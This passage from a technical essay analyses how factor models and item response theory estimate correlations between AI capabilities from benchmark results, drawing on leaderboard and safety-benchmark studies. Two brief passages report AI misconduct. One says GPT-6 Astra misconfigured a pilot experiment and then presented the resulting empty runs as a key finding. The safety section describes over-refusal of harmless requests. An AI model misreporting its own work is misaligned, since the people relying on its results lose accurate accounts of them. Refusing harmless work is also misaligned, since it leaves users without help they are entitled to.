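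The narrow spread does matter if the developer wants to know how many models exceed some threshold. The model with a prediction of 0.72 has about a 6% chance of having a coding ability above 2. Counting predictions above 2 would miss such cases, so the developer should add up the probabilities or count draws above 2.

### A benchmark score is not a capability

Nobody can check the prediction of 0.72 directly, because coding ability is unobserved. The developer can observe the model's result on a coding benchmark, but that result is harder to predict. A new benchmark like the four in the example would have a loading of 0.71 on coding ability, so the expected result is 0.71 × 0.72 = 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Across all models, the mathematics results explain 29% of the variance in coding ability but only 14% of the variance in a single coding benchmark. A good prediction of coding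 ability can therefore still be far from the benchmark result.

One benchmark can also predict another better than the underlying capabilities would justify, if the two share a multiple-choice format or leaked questions. Studies of AI systems almost always test predictions of benchmark results, so they may understate or overstate how well one capability predicts another.

The largest such study is by Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 language models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 benchmark datasets. They fitted an item response model with one general ability and three further ones to 55 of the language models, and used it to predict the results of the other ten. They repeated this for 20 random splits.

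For each new model, an algorithm chose questions one at a time, picking those whose answers would most improve the predictions. After 16 questions, the predicted accuracy on 112 held-out tasks was off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128, it was off by less than 6. When the selection also factored in how many tokens (the units of text that models process) each question used, the error fell below 7 points after 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

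Krumdick and colleagues scored each new model by its posterior mode, using a normal prior with the covariances among the training models' abilities. Results on one ability therefore inform the scores on the others, as in joint scoring. They did not use plausible values, and this application does not require restoring the correlations.

The several-ability model generally predicted held-out tasks better than a model with a single ability, especially when the questions came from many different tasks. So a capability profile seems to carry information beyond an AI model's overall level. But in one comparison, once there were 1,024 questions, a plain regression from the observed answers to each target task predicted better than the several-ability model. The regression has no abilities in it, so with enough data, predicting benchmark results doesn't require measuring capabilities.

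These predictions were easier than predicting a truly new capability. The tasks were new only to the model under test, since the difficulty of every question was already known from the 55 training models. The split was by task, so a held-out task could come from the same benchmark as the tasks used for testing. The error of 7 points is also hard to interpret without knowing how much models differ. If accuracies on a task were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9 points, always guessing the average would do about as well. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them.

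Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, removed the first of these advantages. Their method estimates a question's characteristics from its text, so it can make predictions for questions that no model has answered. They trained it on one of 11 scenarios, such as mathematics problems or factual questions, and tested it on all of them. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a correct answer than to an incorrect one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

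The method predicted well within a scenario. Across scenarios, it still predicted to some extent which models would answer a given question correctly. It was much worse at predicting which questions a given model would answer correctly, and most AUCs for that task were much closer to 0.5. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of each set of AUCs, so even these near-chance figures are for the models on which the method worked best. A model's general standing seems to carry over from one domain to another much better than the details of which questions are hard for it.

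### Benchmark leaders at work

Benchmark results may also fail to predict how well models do the work people want done. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and separately gives models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on such tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led the index.

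Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models had also fallen short in an earlier round. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the tasks over to the AI. That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the average gap between two models is uncertain. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average would have a standard error of 9 points.

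We could infer little about the correlation between the index and performance at work from two models that tied on the index but differed widely at work, because such gaps are normal even when the correlation is high. In the running example, the difference in coding ability between two systems with the same mathematics score has a standard deviation of 1.19. That standard deviation would still be 0.84 if the capabilities correlated at 0.9. Two systems can show only that the correlation isn't perfect, so estimating it requires many.

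The index can also hide differences that matter for a particular job, because it reduces a profile to one number. Lee broke the index down by subject for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall, 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model for programming would have done better to use the software engineering score.

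The choice of work also matters. Real work, like benchmarks, covers more than one capability, so a model can lead on one collection of tasks and trail on another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on those tasks, though it was weak in software engineering.

Hong and colleagues also give reasons why models' performance at work differs from their performance on benchmarks. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. On Epoch's tasks, the models did better at well-defined jobs such as data analysis than at jobs requiring judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about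 the models it was testing. If few benchmarks require the judgement to notice such a mistake, their scores contain little information about that judgement, and no factor score computed from them can add more.

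## How the choice of AI systems sets the correlations

The correlation of 0.6 in the running example applies to one population of AI systems. Scores that reproduce it exactly can still be misleading when used to study a different collection of systems, even on the same benchmarks.

Model size shows how this happens. Suppose that two capabilities, each with variance 1, both depend on s, the standardised logarithm of a system's size:

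mathematics = 0.8s + 0.6u₁

coding = 0.8s + 0.6u₂

u₁ and u₂ stand for everything besides size that affects each capability. They also have variance 1 and are unrelated to size and to each other. Each capability correlates at 0.8 with size, so across all sizes the two capabilities correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among systems of equal size, only u₁ and u₂ vary, so the correlation is 0.

The correlation also depends on the range of sizes. Halving the standard deviation of s would lower the correlation to 0.31, and doubling it would raise the correlation to 0.88. A laboratory could raise the correlation just by adding very small models to its suite.

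A regression fitted to the wrong population can predict poorly. Suppose a system is one standard deviation below average in size but average in mathematics. The regression across all sizes predicts average coding ability. Predicting from the system's size gives −0.8, which is the better guess because, in this example, mathematics results add nothing once the developer knows the size.

### Using the scores on systems of equal size

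Suppose a laboratory tests systems of all sizes on the usual four mathematics and four coding benchmarks, fits one joint model and publishes scores. A reader then picks out systems of about the same size and correlates their mathematics and coding scores. The table shows what the reader would find if the benchmarks had the same errors as before.

| Score | Correlation, all sizes | Correlation, equal size |
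|---|---|---|
| True capabilities | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Bartlett | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Correlation-preserving | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Single joint draw | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Average of very many joint draws | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Correlation-preserving scores and single draws, which are exactly right for the laboratory's population, are wrong for the reader's. Both use the correlation of 0.64 to adjust the coding score based on mathematics results, although mathematics results contain no information about coding among systems of equal size. Bartlett scores avoid this error because they don't use Φ.

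Reliability also depends on the population of systems. Among systems of equal size, capabilities vary less but benchmark errors are just as large, so the reliability of each capability's four benchmarks falls from 0.8 to 0.59.

The laboratory could correct the draws by including size in the conditioning model, much as educational surveys include family background. The model would then center both of a system's capabilities on 0.8s and treat their deviations from that value as uncorrelated. Single joint draws from this model would correlate at 0.64 across all sizes and at 0 among systems of equal size. This requires knowing the sizes, which developers of proprietary systems often keep secret.

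### Model size on a large leaderboard

Real capabilities share more than a dependence on model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All had results on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks such as logical deduction and detecting sarcasm.

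The average rank correlation between two subtasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling attributes from lists, and the lowest was 0.11. When Kearns used an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's scores from the logarithm of the parameter count and correlated the residuals, the average fell to 0.48.

Removing the effect of size reduced the correlation by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48, whereas in the example it eliminated the correlation. We would expect about this much of a fall if size explained 31% of the variance in each subtask. Kearns's curves explained between 12% and 52%.

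Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, though. Developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of data, so scale may still account for some of the remaining 0.48.

Kearns also fitted factor models with five capabilities, with and without size as an influence on them. Each model was fitted to the raw scores and again to scores transformed to turn S-shaped relations into straight lines. When the model used raw scores and left out size, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. When it used transformed scores and included size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, and that an earlier study was wrong to interpret such a factor as general ability.

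The results don't support that conclusion very well. With transformed scores but without size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same split, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variance in that factor. How the shared variance divides among factors also depends partly on how the analyst rotates them.

Measures of fit were mixed. On the transformed scores, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit, was 0.062 without size and 0.068 with it. AIC and BIC, which weigh fit against the number of parameters, were better with size included. That would happen whenever size helps to predict the capabilities, whether or not a general ability also exists.

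Kearns's last experiment tests prediction more directly. For each subtask, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18 and used them to predict scores on the one left out. Kearns fitted the prediction on the 80% of models with the lowest scores on that subtask and tested it on the top 20%, which resembles forecasting the results of stronger future models.

| Predictor | Average squared error |
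|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other subtasks | 1.47 |
| Capabilities from the factor model with size | 1.16 |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single subtask, about sequences of events in time, accounts for 70% of it. Size alone did much worse than either. On this leaderboard, results on some tasks help to predict results on another in a way that size cannot, although all the subtasks come from one benchmark and share a multiple-choice format.

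### Shared base models and training choices

Many systems on public leaderboards are fine-tunes, which are base models that have been trained further. A fine-tune inherits most of its base model's strengths and weaknesses, so differences between base models can create correlations among capabilities, just as differences in size can.

Suppose one base model is two units better than another at both mathematics and coding. Each has 100 fine-tunes, whose mathematics and coding abilities vary independently around those of the base model with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two abilities is 0 within each family but 0.5 across all 200 systems. Adding another hundred fine-tunes of the same two models would leave it at 0.5, but adding fine-tunes of a third base model might change it a lot.

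*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the base model as a common confounder of this kind. It covers more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. After controlling for the base model, it finds a causal chain of three capabilities, from general problem-solving to instruction-following to mathematical reasoning.

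The direction of this chain depends on the method's assumptions, since the data are leaderboard results, not experiments. But controlling for the base model is right for a developer who wants to know whether more mathematics training would improve a model's coding. The developer is starting from one particular base, so differences between base models don't answer that question.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separated more of these influences, using over 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. It recorded each model's size, architecture, type of post-training (the training that follows the main run) and contributor, a category that combines who submitted the model with how well they documented it. Contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for type of post-training.

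Their preferred factor model has uncorrelated abilities: one general ability that affects every question and one specific to each benchmark. A factor model with six freely correlated abilities, as in the running example, fitted the correlations among questions equally well (both had an RMSEA of 0.05). But it was much worse at predicting held-out answers, with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the preferred model. Its flexible Φ may have fitted accidental patterns in the data.

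Hardy and colleagues then regressed these abilities on size, post-training and contributor. General ability rose by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters, and this slope was very stable. The specific ability for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, rose by 0.52, while the other specific abilities rose or fell by 0.13 or less. So a wider range of sizes mostly adds variance in general ability, which raises the correlations between all the benchmarks.

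Post-training can lower correlations. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the specific ability for following instructions and 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though the second estimate was much less stable. Mixing tuned and untuned models would therefore lower the correlation between those two benchmarks, even though model size raises it.

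Hardy and colleagues also came close to using averaged plausible values. They ranked models by a weighted mean of posterior draws for general ability and compared this ranking with the leaderboard's. The rank correlation was 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Because this comparison covers a single ability, it does not show how averaging affects correlations between abilities in real AI data.

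### Benchmarks that span several years

Release dates create correlations too, because newer models are usually better at nearly everything. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated rank correlations between pairs of them. The median correlation was 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of φ, the correlation between the underlying capabilities, just as 0.3/0.5 recovers the true 0.6 in the running example:

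0.68 / 0.79 ≈ 0.86

The division is exact if every benchmark has the same loading on its own capability and none on any other. Epoch AI's data only partly fit these assumptions. One category, "Other", is not a capability. If the benchmarks within a category measure somewhat different skills, 0.79 is too low an estimate of how well each benchmark measures its own capability, and 0.86 is too high an estimate of φ. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

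Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from a wide range of dates tend to correlate more. METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

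If φ were 0.86 and release date and training compute together explained 64% of the variance in each capability, the correlation among systems of the same date and compute would be (0.86 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.61. If they explained 81%, it would be only 0.26. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs the lower correlation, not φ.

Epoch AI cites the strong agreement between benchmarks as a reason to combine them into a single index. That agreement is a good reason to use the index for tracking progress since 2019, but a weaker one for comparing the current leading systems.

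### Small samples and related systems

Early factor studies of language models had few systems to work with. As Kearns recounts, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, ranging from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated more strongly with the logarithm of model size (0.70) than with language modelling (0.43) or reasoning (0.51).

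Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They tried to fit a statistical model with categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. Instead they found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in results. The size of the language models explained a quarter of the variance in that factor.

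In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Their factor model sets the correlations between factors in Φ to zero, so the study can't be used to estimate how strongly the capabilities correlate. The factor model can still fit correlated task results, because each task may load on several factors.

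They also checked the stability of their factors by removing a random 30% of the models, five times. The factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. But a random 70% of the models has roughly the same mix of sizes, dates and families as the full set, so this check doesn't show that the factors would reappear in a different population.

Even for a fixed population, a small sample leaves Φ uncertain. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for an observed correlation of 0.6, calculated with the standard approximation for normal variables. The calculation treats the capabilities as directly observed, so accounting for benchmark error would widen every interval.

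| Independent systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.41 to 0.74 |
| 134 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| 591 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 4,395 | 0.58 to 0.62 |

These intervals assume independent systems, but fine-tunes of one base model are not independent. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication. A leaderboard can list thousands of models that come from a small number of base models, which makes estimates look more precise than they are.

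For example, suppose a suite has 200 systems, made up of ten fine-tunes of each of 20 base models, and the base model explains 80% of the variance in each capability. If the two capabilities correlate equally within and between families, the sampling variance of the correlation is larger than for 200 independent systems by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.8² = 6.8

The suite then provides about as much information as 30 independent systems, and the interval for a correlation of 0.6 is close to the one in the first row of the table. Similarly, the 4,395 models on the leaderboard may provide far less information than 4,395 independent models would. An analyst can account for this by resampling whole families of models instead of single models when calculating the uncertainty.

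### How the prior on Φ shapes the draws

An analyst who draws plausible values from a Bayesian model has to choose a prior for Φ. The prior is a distribution that describes which correlations are plausible before seeing the data, and the choice matters more when there are fewer systems.

Suppose the prior for one correlation centres on zero and gives it a 95% chance of lying between −0.53 and 0.53. If 29 independent systems show a correlation of 0.6, combining the prior with these data gives an estimate of about 0.45. With 134 systems the estimate would be 0.56, and with 4,395 it would be 0.60.

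The prior then affects each kind of score differently. If the capabilities of the 29 systems really correlate at 0.6, but the analyst uses the estimate of 0.45 in the prior, with the usual eight benchmarks, single joint draws would correlate at about 0.53, because the benchmark results pull them partway back towards 0.6. Correlation-preserving scores would correlate at exactly 0.45. Averages of very many draws would correlate at 0.63, which is nearly right only because averaging inflates the correlation by about as much as the prior lowered it.

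A prior that treats all possible correlation matrices as equally likely looks neutral but can be strong. With two capabilities, it gives every correlation between −1 and 1 the same probability. But correlations in a larger matrix constrain one another, so most matrices with many capabilities have correlations near zero. With q capabilities, the prior standard deviation of each correlation is 1/√(q + 1), or 0.58 for two capabilities, 0.33 for eight and 0.17 for 35. A laboratory that uses this prior and divides its benchmarks among many capabilities is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the capabilities hardly correlate.

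The studies above found positive correlations among AI capabilities, so a prior centred on a positive value would often be more sensible. But those correlations come from particular populations of models, and a prior based on models from 2019 to 2025 would be too high for a suite of models from a single month. When there are few systems, the analyst should repeat the draws under several priors and report how much the correlations change.

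### Correlations between safety abilities

Two recent studies estimate abilities first and then correlate the estimates, so errors in the estimates could affect the correlations. The first, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and 134 of the models had complete enough results for the factor analysis.

The study found three factors that explain 77% of the variance in the models' scores:

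- refusal strictness, which is high in models that refuse harmful requests but also refuse harmless ones that look suspicious
- truthfulness
- contextual harm, which rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC

Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. Correlations among language models therefore need not be high, at least for behaviour that developers can choose to train in different ways.

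The study scored each benchmark with its own item response model, then ran a factor analysis on the eight scores. According to its appendix, errors in the scores lower the correlations between them, so the true correlations between factors may be higher than reported. This problem seems smaller than the appendix implies. If the errors are independent across benchmarks, the correlation between two benchmarks is reduced by a multiplier for each one. Multiplying each benchmark's loadings by its own multiplier reproduces the lower correlations exactly and leaves the factor correlations, Φ, unchanged. The multipliers should also be close to 1, because each benchmark has 200 to 1,318 questions.

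Score error would matter much more if someone computed a score for each factor and correlated the scores. The two benchmarks for contextual harm correlate at only 0.58, which gives that factor's score a reliability of about 0.73. Three of the refusal benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.78 when all are scored in the same direction, which gives a reliability of about 0.91. If each benchmark measures only its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.65, the different scores would correlate as follows.

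| Score | Correlation between refusal strictness and contextual harm |
|---|---|
| Single draws from separate models | 0.44 |
| Plain averages of the benchmarks | 0.53 |
| Single joint draws | 0.65 |
| Average of very many joint draws | 0.75 |

The choice of score could move the correlation by 0.3, much more than any plausible error from the number of questions.

The correlation of 0.65 is also subject to sampling error. With 134 independent models, its 95% interval would run from 0.54 to 0.74, but the models are not independent. Alibaba's Qwen models alone make up 36 of the original 192. The study also analyzed the answers to individual questions directly, and the results supported at least two dimensions. But that analysis assumed uncorrelated abilities, so it can't confirm the figure of 0.65.

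The post accompanying *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cautions that its question parameters apply to this set of models and that future models will need their own calibration. The same caution applies to Φ. If several developers reduced unnecessary refusals while their models still refused harmful requests, refusal strictness and contextual harm might correlate less in the next generation of models.

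### Thirty-five abilities from 41 models

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as probability, polynomials and diagnosing errors. A language model marked which abilities each question requires, and experts checked a sample of its work. Zhang and colleagues then used a neural version of item response theory to estimate the abilities of 41 models from their answers to three mathematics benchmarks.

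In a comparison of models ranging from 0.5 billion parameters up to GPT-5.1, the median rank correlation between estimates of the *same* ability from different benchmarks was 0.66. If the benchmarks give equally accurate estimates with unrelated errors, this figure is closer to a reliability than to a correlation between capabilities. It is low for such a wide range of models, and it would be lower still among models of similar strength.

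At that reliability, score error could greatly change the correlations between abilities. Two abilities with a true correlation of 0.9 would appear to correlate at 0.59 if estimated from different benchmarks.

Estimating two abilities from the same benchmark can instead make their correlation look too high, because the abilities share questions. The ability "synthesis and evaluation" applies to 59% to 66% of the questions in each benchmark, so a lucky answer will often raise the estimates of several abilities together. If the true correlation were 0.3 and the errors correlated at 0.6, the estimates would correlate at 0.40.

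The sample also has only 41 models from which to estimate correlations for 595 pairs of abilities. Even with independent models and perfect measurement, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.77. The models are not independent, since nineteen of them come from two generations of Qwen, including six base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

The benchmarks provide almost no data on some of the abilities. "Abstraction and generalization" has five questions across all three benchmarks. Two others, constructing procedures and carrying them out, have none, so their estimates stay at their starting values throughout training. A correlation between either of these two and any other ability would be meaningless.

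## When the measurement model does not fit benchmark data

AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions, which seems to avoid the problem with averaging plausible values. Under a model of individual questions, such as the Rasch model, each answer narrows the posterior for a system's ability. If the posterior is narrow enough, the plausible values drawn from it contain almost no noise, so averaging them barely changes their correlations.

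Suppose each of the eight benchmarks in the running example has 1,000 questions, and an analyst fits a model with one mathematics ability and one coding ability to the individual answers. The posterior standard deviation of each ability is a few hundredths of a unit, so single draws, averages and posterior means are practically identical. But they all give a correlation between mathematics and coding of about 0.48 instead of 0.6.

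The posterior is so narrow because the model assumes that answers are independent given the ability. In the example they aren't, because half the variance of each benchmark's score comes from skills specific to that benchmark, which affect all 1,000 of its questions. The model has no term for these skills, so it treats their variance as variance in ability. The estimate of mathematics ability is in effect the plain average of the four mathematics benchmarks, and plain averages correlate at 0.48. The actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.46, more than ten times what the posterior implies.

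An analyst can detect this fault by estimating mathematics ability from two of the mathematics benchmarks and again from the other two. If the model fit the data, the estimates would correlate at almost 1, but in the example they correlate at 0.67.

Tests within a single benchmark can't separate the capability from skills peculiar to that benchmark. If all the questions come from one benchmark, the two look like a single ability, and the model can fit very well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* counts the good fit of Rasch and two-parameter models to AI benchmark data among the field's successes, but a good fit within one benchmark doesn't show that its questions measure only the capability.

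Dependence within small groups of questions does less harm. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. Among the top 12 models, failures within a family correlated at only 0.09 to 0.20. At 0.20, four variants provide as much information as 2.5 independent questions. Adding more families makes up for the lost information.

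*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* illustrates how a question-level model can lead to overconfident conclusions. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analysed the answers of 29 language models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in eight subject areas. They concluded that the test measures one general ability, mainly because a coefficient for the strength of that ability was 0.998.

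The formula for this coefficient uses the loadings from a one-ability model and treats all other variance as independent error, which averages out over 428 questions. Loadings of only 0.45 would give 0.99, so the high value is nearly automatic. Subject labels explained little of how the questions behaved, which supports a single ability. But mathematics ability, estimated from the mathematics questions alone, correlated at 0.81 with overall ability. If both estimates were as precise as the coefficient implies, about a third of the variance in mathematics ability would be separate from overall ability.

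The analyst can correct the fault by adding an ability for each benchmark, as Hardy and colleagues did, or by treating each benchmark's percentage correct as one measurement. Either way, the posterior variance in the example returns to about 0.185, and averaging again inflates the correlation to 0.70.

### Errors that capabilities share

Benchmark-specific variance lowers the correlation, whereas errors shared by mathematics and coding benchmarks raise it. Prompt format is one source of such errors. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same AI model gets different scores on the same BigCodeBench problems under two prompt formats.

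Suppose skill at handling the format accounts for 10% of the variance in all eight benchmarks, replacing some of the benchmark-specific variance. Two mathematics benchmarks then correlate at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a mathematics benchmark correlates with a coding benchmark at 0.4 instead of 0.3. A factor model that leaves out the format estimates the correlation between the capabilities as 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Single joint draws and correlation-preserving scores also correlate at 0.67, and averages of many joint draws correlate at 0.74.

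The two faults can also cancel. The question-level model that ignores benchmark-specific variance gives a correlation of 0.57 with a 10% format effect and the correct 0.60 with a 14% effect. In the second case, an analyst who knew the true correlation would wrongly conclude that the model was sound.

An analyst cannot detect a format effect from the eight columns of scores if it affects all of them equally, because more strongly related capabilities would produce the same pattern. To detect it, the analyst has to vary the format. If mathematics scores correlate more strongly with coding scores from the same format than with coding scores from a different one, the formats are contributing to the correlation.

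For agents, the scaffold can play the same part. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, divided the variance in ability across 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. Among the 35 runs where language models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate them, the language model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. Suppose these shares held for two capabilities and each scaffold helped both equally. If the language models' own abilities correlated at 0.6, the agents' abilities would correlate at

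0.81 × 0.6 + 0.14 = 0.63

Someone choosing a complete agent would want this figure, but 0.6 would be more useful for comparing language models, because the scaffold's contribution would then be a shared error.

The shares are uncertain, though. Across all 166 runs, Bulut estimates the scaffold's share at 38%, which would raise the correlation to 0.70. Because 93 of the 111 language models ran in only one scaffold, the data can hardly separate the scaffold's effect from the language model's. Running each language model in several scaffolds would make it possible to separate them.

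Leaked questions can raise a system's score on a single benchmark, if it has trained only on that benchmark's questions, or raise several capabilities together, if it has trained on many benchmarks. In the ranking by Xie and colleagues, 17 of the top 20 language models belong to one series of fine-tunes. Users of the leaderboard's forum had already questioned that series' unusually strong results, but we cannot tell from the ranking whether leaks caused them. An analyst could investigate by comparing these systems' results on old questions with their results on new ones of similar difficulty.

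### Ceilings and floors

A benchmark doesn't distinguish between systems that get nearly everything right, or between systems that get everything wrong. This can change the estimated correlation a good deal. Suppose half the systems in the example get the top score on every mathematics benchmark, and half get the lowest score on every coding benchmark. A linear factor model would then estimate the correlation between the two capabilities at 0.47 instead of 0.6.

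Ceiling and floor effects can make one capability look like two. If two of the mathematics benchmarks are too easy for half the systems and the other two are too hard for half, benchmarks of similar difficulty correlate at 0.43 and those of different difficulty at 0.31. A factor analysis would then find an "easy mathematics" factor and a "hard mathematics" factor that correlate at 0.72, although all four benchmarks measure the same ability. Warning signs include factors that group benchmarks by difficulty or age instead of content, and scores that pile up at one end of the scale.

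An item response model fits such data better because its S-shaped curve allows for ceilings. But a score at the ceiling still gives little information about how far above it the system's ability lies. The posterior for that ability is wide, so the system's averaged score depends more on its other capabilities. Including hard questions doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, all the language models failed 85 of the original 513 questions, and the remaining questions measured the strongest models least precisely.

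Kelly and colleagues widened the differences among high-scoring models by requiring consistency. They ran each question six times and estimated two probabilities for each of 18 AI models. The first is the probability that a single answer is correct. The second is the probability that all sixteen answers are correct when the model answers each of the four questions in a family four times. The table shows the estimates for five of the 18 models.

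| AI model | Single answer correct | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points when all sixteen answers had to be correct. The top five models averaged 85.8% by the stricter standard. Yet the 18 models rank almost identically on the two measures (rank correlation 0.995). Requiring consistency mostly widens existing differences between models, so it can change a linear correlation with another capability without measuring anything new.

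A benchmark can also measure something different near its ceiling. In this study, 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception. By the stricter standard, the top nine models' scores spanned 28 percentage points on vision tasks and 15 on mathematical and algorithmic ones. The total score therefore depends more on vision among strong models, but a factor model gives it the same loadings for every system. Fitting the model separately to strong and weak systems, with enough of each, would show whether the loadings differ.

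### Skewed or clustered abilities

The formulas for the posterior assume that abilities follow a normal distribution. In a linear factor model, however, single joint draws still correlate at 0.6 when abilities are skewed or clustered, because calculating their covariance requires only the correct loadings, error variances and Φ.

Wrongly assuming a normal distribution distorts individual scores more. Suppose mathematics ability falls into two clusters of equal size, centred on −0.9 and 0.9, with an overall variance of 1. A system whose Bartlett score is exactly 0.9 probably belongs to the upper cluster, and the best estimate of its ability from the mathematics benchmarks is about 0.87. The normal model gives 0.72 because it shrinks the estimate towards the middle of the population, where there are few systems. If the benchmarks are reliable enough, a histogram of the Bartlett scores would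 show two humps.

Item response models do not protect correlations in this way, and the software that fits them may also fail. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions using question parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. They combined three item response models with four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

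The classical methods could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues examined rankings, predictions and question parameters, not correlations between capabilities, so we can only infer the consequences for Φ.

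The number of systems needed depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Bulut reports from the same study that 30 test-takers are too few to recover question parameters well. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for a two-parameter model. Its two-parameter fit used only 15 language models and did not converge, and the estimated abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1.

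Difficulties can be estimated from fewer systems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated them from 12 language models, then repeated the estimation with each model left out in turn. The new estimates always correlated with the originals at more than 0.9. This shows stability more than accuracy, because each new set of estimates shares 11 models with the original.

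Shared base models are a problem here too. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 language models from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Question difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992, but the halves probably shared most families, so the difficulties might not hold for models from new families.

The software can add error. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that py-irt, a popular program for variational inference, was much less accurate than the alternatives.

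Poor question parameters don't always distort the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a model with discrimination parameters fitted much better than the Rasch model, but Bulut found that the ability estimates from the two models correlated at 0.995. When each system answers 500 questions, each question's exact weight hardly affects the total. The posterior variance and estimated correlations can still differ, so an analyst who draws plausible values should compare the variance and correlations under both models.

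### Benchmarks that mix capabilities

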